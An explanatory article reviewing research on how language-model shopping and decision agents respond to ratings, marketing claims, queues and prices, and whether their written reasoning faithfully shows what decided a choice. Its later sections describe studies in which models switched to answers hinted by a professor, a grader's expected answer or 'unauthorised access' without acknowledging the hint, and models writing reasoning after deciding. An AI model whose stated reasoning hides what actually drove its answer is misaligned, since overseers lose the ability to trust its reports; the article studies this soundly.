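People may respond much less than models to the same kinds of cue. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* compares 17 models with 30 people choosing from the same pairs of products. A higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a lower price 9 points, and a line of marketing text such as "This product is a best seller!" 10 points. Only the effect of the marketing text was statistically significant. A higher rating alone raised the likelihood by more than 30 points for most of the models, and by 81 points for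 o4-mini, an early reasoning model.

The models seem to have looked at ratings first and used prices mainly to break ties. When two products had different ratings, Llama 4 Maverick was 30 points more likely to choose one if it was cheaper. When the ratings were equal, it was 93 points more likely. Ratings are evidence of quality, but according to the paper they often correlate poorly with more objective measures, so a small difference in rating shouldn't decide the choice. Writing out their thinking before each action evidently didn't stop the models from relying on such differences.

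A statement about the user could determine whether the models responded to the marketing text. After reading that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the models almost stopped responding to them. When the user valued such recommendations, the models followed them nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating. Discounting recommendations the user distrusts is sensible, but largely ignoring price goes too far, since a person who values experts usually still cares what a product costs.

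A product's position on the page also affects what models buy, even when the order is random. Five of Kireyev's 28 models, all of them small, picked the hotel listed first at least 88% of the time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also reports large position effects that vary by model.

### Claims that only look like evidence

A claim about customers or experts is good evidence only if it is true, and a shopping agent often can't verify it. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash on skincare products, with one well-known brand among nine invented ones. When all ten products had the same specifications, the models recommended the well-known brand in every one of 670 trials. This could be a reasonable inference, because a brand's reputation is some evidence when nothing else distinguishes the products.

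Chu and Hou then added marketing text to an invented brand and left its specifications unchanged. Without this text, models chose the invented brand about 4% of the time.

| Marketing text | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority, such as a clinical trial | 69% | 55% | 99% | 73% |
| Customer testimonials and similar social proof | 69% | 7% | 81% | 51% |
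| Scarcity | 32% | 0% | 1% | 12% |

The models mostly resisted sales pressure but often accepted a claim about a clinical trial that Chu and Hou had made up. This claim of authority helped the invented brand as much as an extra 0.17 stars or a price cut of about 15%. If sellers of bad creams can invent a trial as easily as sellers of good ones, the claim should barely change the odds that a cream is good. The sellers' deposits described earlier were better evidence, because a dishonest seller risked losing the money.

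Some of Claude Sonnet's choices look like suspicion. A moderate claim of authority persuaded it 55% of the time, but a more aggressive claim persuaded it only 9% of the time, and a moderate claim combined with testimonials did so 21% of the time. Both changes made GPT-4o-mini easier to persuade. Choices alone can't show that Claude Sonnet considered the seller's motives, and the aggressive claim may have failed for some other reason.

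The effect of a claim also depended on how many brands made it. When one invented brand used the authority text, the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine used it, the share recovered to 94%. We would expect this pattern from a buyer who understood that a claim everyone makes can't separate good products from bad ones, but also from a model that only looks for differences between listings.

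### Does reasoning help with persuasion?

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning by running the same six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning off and at a high setting. The models powered 3,600 agents that bought groceries through a web browser. The agents each made six choices between pairs of products.

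In some runs, the shop preselected one product in each pair. In others, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Across the whole experiment, agents that ignored these cues would have chosen the favoured products half the time.

| Cue | Favoured product chosen, reasoning off | Favoured product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected by the shop | 92% | 86% |
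| Labelled highest in customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

If the label is true, both changes are improvements, though small ones, because customer satisfaction is evidence of quality and preselection is at best a weak recommendation. Even with high reasoning, the agents kept the preselected product 86% of the time, although the shop had picked it at random and they could have changed it with one click. The fall in keeping the preselected product came mainly from the larger models, and the rise for the satisfaction label came mainly from the smaller ones.

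Reasoning can also help a buyer resist an inflated opening price. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over second-hand goods and apartments. Each side had a target price, and in some negotiations the seller had instructions to open above its target. This raised the final price by about 29% of the gap between the two targets when the buyer was Qwen2.5, and by about 18% when the buyer was QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5.

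When the buyers knew about the tactic, the increase fell to about 14% of the gap for Qwen2.5 and to zero for QwQ. Another reasoning model, o1, resisted the tactic no better than GPT-4o without a warning, but clearly better with one. In one such negotiation, the seller of an apartment opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o settled at $2,400 while o1 held out for $1,950.

An opening price is normally some evidence of what the seller will accept, but it is much weaker evidence once the buyer knows that the seller has inflated it. The reasoning models made better use of this knowledge, and they did best when the prompt stated the seller's strategy. These models are old by now, but the result counts against the idea that reasoning makes models ignore context.

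### Reading too much into a price

Models can also infer too much. To measure how price affects demand, a researcher has to change the price and keep everything else the same. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that changing the price also changes what a model assumes about the rest of the situation. They presented GPT-4o-mini with 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the regular one, and asked it to fill in details that the prompt left open. At higher prices, the model assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that a competing product cost more and that the product would expire later.

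These assumptions are reasonable when someone comes across a price in a shop. Milk at half price may well be close to its expiry date, and an expensive carton may be in a shop where everything is expensive. But the assumptions spoil the experiment by partly offsetting the effect of the price itself. In a survey of about 1,000 people, purchases fell steadily as prices rose. GPT-4o-mini's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

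The same prompt can be interpreted as a question about whether a customer would buy a product that happens to be priced at $2, or about whether the customer would buy it if an experimenter set the price to $2. The price carries information about the shop and the product in the first case, but not when an experimenter draws it at random. Similarly, the wait in the queue game carries no information about value when nobody is informed.

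The prices a shopping agent sees are usually informative, so it can be reasonable to be suspicious of a very low one. Several of the models Kireyev tested preferred slightly more expensive hotel rooms to the very cheapest ones, even after allowing for reviews, stars and other features. GPT-5.4 Nano's choices implied a 65% chance of picking a room from the second-cheapest tenth of prices over an otherwise identical room from the cheapest tenth. It may have taken the lowest prices as a sign that something was wrong. In the benchmark, though, Kireyev drew each price at random from the hotel's usual range, so some of the price difference carried no information about the rooms.

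Stating the details that the model would otherwise guess does not reliably improve its predictions. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. They had stopped reading too much into the price and instead just compared the two prices, much as a model following the payoff-only rule compares payoffs. Adding personal details about the customers, from 14 characteristics up to 30, improved the predictions at first and then made them worse.

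Telling the model that the price was random worked better. It reduced the error in predicted purchases for every model Gui and Toubia tested, including reasoning models, by 1% to over 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between simulated and real purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still large. The new prompt also told the model to act as an expert predicting what customers would do, while the old one told it to be a customer. This change of role may account for some of the improvement.

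## Does the written reasoning show what decided the choice?

GPT-4o's reasoning in the queue game compared payoffs and never mentioned the other buyers. The text would look the same whether the other buyers had no effect on the model's choice or affected it but were left out.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a reasoning trace describes what determined the answer. A trace that omits a cue is unfaithful if the cue changed the choice. If the cue had no effect, the trace can still be fully faithful, and the problem is that the model didn't use the cue in its decision.

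### Four combinations

To find out whether a cue changed a choice, an experimenter has to vary only the cue. In the queue game, this means giving the model the same wait and payoffs twice, once with no informed buyers and once with half the buyers informed, then comparing the choices and the traces. The table gives invented traces for a three-week wait in the half-informed condition, where the game's solution is to order.

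| | Model orders, but refuses if nobody is informed | Model refuses in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the earlier buyers | "Two people ordered, and one probably knew the value, so I'll order." | "The queue may be a good sign, but 2.75 is less than 4.00, so I won't order." |
| Trace leaves them out | "The product seems worth the wait, so I'll order." | "2.75 is less than 4.00, so I won't order." |

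The trace that says the product "seems worth the wait" is unfaithful, because the model would have refused without the informed buyers. The trace that only compares 2.75 with 4.00 accurately shows how the model decided, though the decision was poor. The trace in which the model calls the queue a good sign and then decides on cost alone is easy to misjudge, because it does mention the queue. But the figure of 2.75 still assumes even odds, so the model didn't use the good sign in its calculation.

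An unchanged choice isn't always a mistake, since ordering at a one-week wait is right with or without informed buyers. A fee of 0.50 charged only to this buyer would lower the value of ordering from 4.75 to 4.25 without informed buyers, and from 4.22 to 3.72 with them. Only a model that used the information in the queue would then change its choice between the two conditions.

Some measures of faithfulness can't detect an ignored cue at all. One score in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) is

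score = 1 − (cases where the answer changes and the explanation omits the cue ÷ all cases).

A shopping agent that never noticed a queue, and so never mentioned it or changed its choice because of it, would get a perfect 1. The paper acknowledges this problem and also reports how often explanations mention the cue when the answer does change.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) raises a related objection to counting a cue as relevant only when it changes the answer. A cue that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't. The paper instead measures whether explanations mention a cue more often when its effect is larger. This is an improvement, but the correlation is undefined for a model whose explanations always or never mention the cue.

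### What Llama-70B's record leaves open

At a one-week wait, Llama-70B failed the test for buying less when others might be informed, and the published account of its reasoning compares 4.75 with 4.00. The model seems to have neither used nor mentioned the possibility that others were informed, so the reasoning may well be accurate. But Zhang and colleagues don't give the model's purchase rates at one week, so a small effect is possible.

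At two weeks, the informed buyers clearly changed the choice, raising the purchase rate from 18.6% to 88.5%. Of the orders in the half-informed condition, at least

(88.5 − 18.6) ÷ 88.5 = 79%

would not have happened without them. This gives a minimum for how many traces should mention them. If only 30% of the traces behind those orders did, at least 49% of the orders would have depended on something that the reasoning left out. Zhang and colleagues published no trace for a two-week wait, so we can't say whether Llama-70B's reasoning there was faithful.

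Even a full set of traces might not show what the model was responding to. It could have inferred quality from the earlier order, or become more likely to choose products that experts might buy. Results from earlier products could also have affected its choice. Each simulated consumer saw 26 products, and Zhang and colleagues fed earlier results back to the models where an experiment's design required it. If they did so here, the two conditions differed in the results the model had seen as well as in the rules. Giving each consumer a single product, as Kong and colleagues did, avoids this second difference.

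### Hints that models use without mentioning

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran the best-known experiment on unreported cues. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the design. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The six kinds of hint included a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a model gave the hinted answer, another model checked whether the reasoning behind that answer mentioned the hint. Claude's reasoning did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

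*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 openly available reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer after a hint given in words. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

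Young also classified the same traces by searching for keywords, with a panel of three models deciding the unclear cases.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
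| The answer that the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Of these cues, the professor's opinion is the most like a queue, because it shows what someone who may know the answer thinks. It also produced the largest disagreement between the two methods. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the other method used Claude Sonnet 4 to check whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. In many traces, the model seems to have mentioned the professor, argued for the answer on other grounds, and still switched to the professor's answer. A mention alone is therefore weak evidence about what decided a choice, even when the cue did change it.

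DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the original, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's standard for an acknowledgement was broader, so the higher score doesn't show that models have become more faithful. Comparisons within Young's test are better evidence of progress. In that test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) did so more often than the older QwQ-32B (56.3%).

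Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may be chance. Young ran each question once without a hint, and a model can change its answer between runs for no particular reason. Models switched answers in 186 of 5,976 runs (about 3%) when the wrong answer was moved to the top of the list, and in 650 runs (about 11%) when the hint was a supposed earlier answer. If chance switches are equally common in both, they could account for more than a quarter of those 650 cases, and in those cases the hint would have had no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge.

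Whether a model mentions a cue may also depend on whether it treats the cue as helpful or harmful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A queue that correctly signals quality is a helpful hint, so a model could conceivably use it without mentioning it.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have left it out because the prompt asked them to select one answer.

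A shopping agent's customer often can't tell from the agent's stated reason what decided its choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, agents returned a product name and a brief reason for choosing it. A randomly assigned "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 5.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 1.8% with GPT-4.1. A brief reason for choosing one product leaves little room to explain why the agent rejected another.

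In all these experiments, the researchers had to choose a cue before testing it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for cues. Its program uses models to propose factors that might affect a decision, varies each one, and flags those that change decisions without appearing in the reasoning as a justification. On a loan-approval task, it found such a factor in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The same method could search product pages for cues nobody has thought to test.

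### Noticing a problem and not acting on it

A model can also identify the right consideration and then decide badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four recent models manage stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer demand surges, port congestion and four other kinds of problem from noisy weekly reports. Each week they placed an order and wrote down their reasons.

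For comparison, Deb and Krishnan built a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same reports, and a simple ordering rule that ignores all the warning signs. Their skill score is

(cost of the simple rule − the model's cost) ÷ (cost of the simple rule − cost of the Bayesian program).

A model that does no better than the simple rule scores 0, and one that matches the Bayesian program scores 1.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill score | Ran short of stock, problem named that week | Ran short of stock, problem not named |
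|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models identified nearly the same share of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them spent more than a rule that didn't take the problems into account. The shortages don't measure this failure well. Models ran short more often in weeks when they had named a problem, probably because serious problems are easier to identify and harder to manage. The two models with negative scores had few shortages but seem to have paid too much to avoid them.

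In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 behaved much like the model that mentions the queue and then uses the old odds. It correctly diagnosed port congestion in week 16, but in week 22 it calculated as if the port were clear. By then it had been out of stock for two weeks and had 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the congestion. It counted these units as available supply, wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline", and ordered nothing.

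A model can identify a problem and still be right not to act on it. GPT-5.4 identified rises in freight rates, but in 87% of the runs with a price spike it never used its option to lock in a rate. Locking in a rate only makes sense before prices peak, so whether this was an error depends on when the model identified the rise.

The gap also appears in simpler tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had Gemma2 27B choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, using a formula that gives extra credit to options it has rarely tried. The researchers scored the calculation and the choice separately. According to Deb and Krishnan's summary, the reasoning was correct in 87% of decisions, but models chose the best option they had already tried over the one they had just calculated to be best.

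Deb and Krishnan also cite research that examined models' internal activity for their beliefs during strategic games. The models' beliefs about their opponent were often accurate, but the models seldom put these beliefs into words, and the beliefs only weakly affected their actions. So a model that neither mentions the other buyers nor responds to them may still represent internally what those buyers probably know.

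### Editing the reasoning

Experimenters can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by changing the text and asking for the answer again, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed stages from Llama-70B's reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) either replaces all the reasoning with three dots or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same both times, the model probably wasn't relying on the text.

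Smaller edits can show which part of the reasoning matters. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deletes one step at a time from the traces of four reasoning models and calls a step critical if the answer is no longer correct without it. This test can miss reasoning that matters, because a model may make the same point twice. If a trace mentions the informed buyers in two places, deleting either passage alone might not reverse the choice, even though deleting both would.

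The last line of a trace can also mislead an experimenter who deletes parts of the trace to see what mattered. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model reading a finished trace mainly follows any explicit statement of the answer. If a queue-game trace ends with "so I should order", the model might still order after an experimenter deletes every earlier reference to the other buyers. That would not show that those references had no influence on the model's original choice.

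Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use edits of this kind to challenge the hint experiments. They argue that a trace compresses the model's reasoning, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete but still reflect that reasoning. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces behind hinted answers omitted the hint, but in many settings, replacing these traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers. In larger models, including the version of Llama-70B that played the queue game, the share of answers that changed reached 72% for one kind of hint but was close to zero for another.

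They then separated two ways a hint can affect an answer. The *direct effect* is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added to the question but the original trace is kept. The *indirect effect* is the change when the question has no hint but the trace is one the model wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and in Llama-70B, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

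This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but a reader of the trace still couldn't tell that the professor had affected the reasoning. Similarly, the sentence "the product seems worth the wait" might lead a model to order, but the model might have written it only because informed buyers were ahead in the queue. To measure this influence in the queue game, an experimenter could take traces from the half-informed condition that don't mention informed buyers, put them into the no-informed prompt, and see whether purchases rise.

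Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma-3-4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the single traces were incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, and someone who read one trace would still have only a 13% chance of seeing a mention. Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions, although the results of the editing tests held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

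### Is the reasoning written after the fact?

Researchers disagree about how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its choice. One view, stated in the title of a 2026 paper, is that *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that had to find the fastest of several runners. The probability of its eventual answer was already 97% at the first step, before it had worked out the speeds. It then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic, which barely changed the probability. In another example, a model's written calculation gave a speed of 0.5 metres per second, while the probability of the correct answer, 1.58, stayed at 89% or higher throughout.

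Researchers on the other side point to tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the written reasoning was necessary for 92% of the HARP competition mathematics problems on which one model finished its reasoning (4,360 of 4,726). The share was between 84% and 90% for the other four models. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can be useful for catching bad behaviour even if they aren't a perfect record of what happened inside the model.

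These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A model that needs intermediate results has to write them down, where a reader can see them, but if it can answer at once, its written reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Most of the hint experiments let the model answer at once, even when the questions are hard, because it can copy the answer from the hint. They show that a model's written reasoning can leave out an influence on its answer, but they may overstate how often this happens when the model has to solve the problem itself.

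*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studies only reasoning traces that improved the model's answer, cutting each one off after each sentence in turn to find when the answer becomes fixed. Even these traces can contain sentences after that point that add nothing. A trace may therefore contain both a useful calculation and an explanation that had no effect on the answer.

A capable model can work out that 4.75 is more than 4.00 without writing anything. It might also favour ordering because the wait is short and add the arithmetic afterwards. A one-line payoff comparison in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the comparison decided the choice. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o because its choices fit its comparison in both conditions.

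Calculating the posterior at a two-week wait takes several linked steps, because the buyer could be second, third or fourth to arrive and the product could be good or worthless. An older model without a reasoning mode probably couldn't do this without writing out the steps, so if they are missing from its trace, it almost certainly didn't do the calculation. A current model might be able to do more of it without writing it out.

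A model can infer that a product is probably good because someone has bought it, without writing that inference down. A trace that only compares payoffs makes a careful inference from the queue unlikely, but it can't rule out a crude one. Llama-70B placed many orders at two weeks, even though the correct odds favoured refusing, and these look like the result of a crude inference.

### What a reader can check

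A reader can't tell from a single trace whether the model left out something that influenced its choice, but can check whether the written argument supports that choice. The reader can start by listing what the task requires. For a three-week wait in the half-informed condition, the list might look like this.

| Question the buyer has to answer | Answer if everyone chooses optimally | Payoff-only trace |
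|---|---|---|
| What does ordering pay? | 4.50 if the product is good, 1.00 if it is worthless | included |
| How many people have ordered? | two | missing |
| Could they have known the value? | yes, each with a 50% chance | missing |
| What would informed buyers do? | order only good products | missing |
| What would uninformed buyers do? | order at one week, refuse at two | missing |
| What is the chance of high value now? | 100% | still 50% |
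| Which payoffs should the buyer compare? | 4.50 and 4.00 | 2.75 and 4.00 |

The list of questions has to come from the task, because a reader who starts from the trace will find correct arithmetic and no obvious gap. If there are no informed buyers, the answer to the third question is no. The buyer can then go straight to the payoffs at even odds, and the same one-line comparison is a complete argument.

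The last two rows matter most when a model discusses the queue and then ignores it. The model could address all the earlier questions and still use 1.75 as the product's average value, so the reader should look for a changed probability and check that the final comparison uses it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* makes a similar distinction for shopping agents, recording separately which factors an agent mentions in its reasoning and which it treats as decisive. Both records come from the agent's own text, so the experimenter still has to change a factor and see whether the agent buys something else to learn whether that factor was decisive.

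## What gets a model to use the signal?

To use a queue as evidence, a buyer has to notice that the wait is informative, work out how the people ahead would have behaved, revise the chance of high value, and act on the revised figure. A model can fail at any of these steps, and fixing one failure may not fix another. For example, better arithmetic won't help a model that never considers the earlier buyers.

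| Step | At a three-week wait in the solved game | Remedies that researchers have tested, mostly on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The wait may reveal the product's quality | Prompts to check for unstated conditions |
| Modelling | Only an informed buyer of a good product orders at two weeks | Warnings about sellers, training against dishonest sellers |
| Updating | The chance of high value rises from 50% to 100% | Training on a Bayesian program's guesses, longer reasoning |
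| Acting | 4.50 is more than 4.00, so order | Reinforcement learning, leaving the last calculation to a program |

Raising the temperature, which Zhang and colleagues tried in the queue game itself, works on none of these steps, although it changed the results.

### Everyday questions with an unstated condition

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

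In the car-wash question, as in the queue game, a number in the prompt makes a quick comparison tempting, but an unstated condition determines the answer. This question is easier because the model doesn't have to interpret other buyers' behavior or revise a probability. It tests only whether the model notices the condition and acts on it.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added figures that encourage planning. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did. These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that a strong model had already failed on.

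Some models noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 44% of all its answers, and in about 60% of those in which it noticed the problem. Wu and colleagues report the second figure as 86% because they leave out the cases in which it noticed and refused outright. When outright refusals are counted, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 is at most 20%.

They then took such cases from four models and asked about the impossible premise without the surrounding plan. All four models got more than 90% of these right. High scores were partly to be expected, since the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. Still, the results suggest that the wording of the request, rather than missing knowledge, kept the models from acting on what they had noticed.

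### Does the condition change the answer?

Wu and colleagues instructed two models to check first whether the task was feasible, and this helped both. But every request in their test has an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The car-wash test has the same weakness, because someone who always says "drive" would pass without considering the car.

Li and colleagues avoid this by pairing each question with a near-identical one in which the condition no longer applies. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough, because a person can carry a lamp. They score a model by

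selectivity = share choosing the more demanding option when the condition applies − share choosing it when the condition is absent.

The test has 100 pairs, and ten models answered each question seven times. A model that ignores the condition scores 0, whatever it prefers, and a perfect model scores 1. Five of the ten models appear here.

| | Condition applies | Condition absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
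| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures overstate human performance, because the same ratings determined which questions went into the test. The better models usually inferred the unstated condition without a hint, except on questions like the car-wash one. Their more common mistake was to apply a condition that wasn't there. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

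Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. The models' preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted that curve towards driving. Six models recommended walking for short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because it hardly favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away.

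A model could likewise treat informed buyers as a fixed bonus for the product and weigh that bonus against the wait. That would fit Llama-70B's choices, since it ordered at two weeks and gave up at three, but nobody has run this kind of sweep on the queue game.

### Prompts that ask for the missing condition

Prompting helped little on the paired questions. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, asking them to reason step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable gain, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek-R1's selectivity. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4 about as accurate when the condition applied, but made it 5 percentage points more likely to choose the demanding option when it didn't.

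A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. DeepSeek-R1's selectivity then fell from 0.84 to 0.53, while its accuracy on the questions where the condition applied hardly changed. The drop would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark made up only of such questions.

A prompt that works alone can also fail inside a longer one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when a reasoning template called STAR was its only instruction. When the same template was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. In the trials with the second prompt, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving.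 The other four correct answers never mentioned it. The sample is small, but it shows both kinds of mismatch between the written reasoning and the choice.

### What success with a prompt would show

Asking the model "what does the wait tell you about the product?" points out the signal. If the model then orders correctly, it can handle the other steps when given that help. If the prompt states the new probability, the model only has to make the final comparison.

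This suggests a series of tests for the queue game. Nobody appears to have published such tests. The other buyers would be computer programs that always choose as in the solved game, so that ordering at three weeks is the right choice.

| Added to the instructions | Steps left to the model | Matching version with no informed buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | nothing |
| A question about what the wait reveals | modelling, updating, acting | the same question |
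| How each type of buyer chooses at each wait | updating, acting | how the uninformed buyers choose |
| "The chance of high value is now 100%" | acting | "The chance of high value is still 50%" |

The row where the model starts ordering shows roughly where its difficulty lies. In the matching version, it should refuse to order every time. If it orders there too, it has learned from the prompt only that queues are good.

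Naming the signal is practical when the designer already knows which feature matters. But a shopping agent reads pages whose informative parts nobody has marked, so it needs a more general instruction. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction could lead the agent to treat uninformative features as signals.

### Learning to read sellers

Modelling matters most when the people who produce the evidence want to mislead. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 seller accounts and 12 buyers, all run by language models. One cheat controlled several of the accounts, advertised poor cars as better ones, and replaced any account whose rating fell too low. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings while the cheat's accounts sank to 0.4 or 0.5, but ordinary buyers did not systematically use the difference.

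Karten and colleagues then gave buyers a sceptical prompt with the usual price range for each level of quality, a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and an instruction to weigh the description against the seller's rating and past purchases. When half the accounts were dishonest, the cheat's share of revenue fell by about 30%. Trade stayed at about the same level, which suggests the prompt didn't just make buyers refuse more often. But because of the warning, buyers didn't have to notice the possible deception themselves or do a good part of the modelling.

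They also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on detecting dishonest listings, the value the buyer got from its purchases, and the health of the market.

The buyer's detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and it bought 11% of the dishonest listings. The gain is small, and the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training. But the market also became harder, as the number of dishonest accounts grew from three to about seven. The buyer's purchase rate for honest listings varied between 17% and 33%, so it did distinguish them from dishonest ones, though it was cautious with both.

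Karten and colleagues had the trained buyer model give its decision without written reasoning. It may have learned to infer a seller's motive from a warm description of a cheap car, or to recognize which ratings and phrases go with bad cars. In the second case, it would probably fail against a dishonest seller with a new style. The study did not test it against sellers that adapt.

### Training a model to update

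*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) worked on the updating step. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the model had to infer what the user cared about from the user's choices.

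In Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds helped meaningfully. According to the paper, they often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations in two ways. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user preferred. In the other, the recommendations came from a program that applied Bayes' rule to the user's choices so far, and they were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B; guessing would give 33% on flights.

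| Gemma 2 9B | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five rounds | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The Bayesian program itself reached 58% after one round and 81% after five. Neither version of the training included hotels or web shopping, so the model had learned something more general than facts about flights. The other two models showed the same order on every task.

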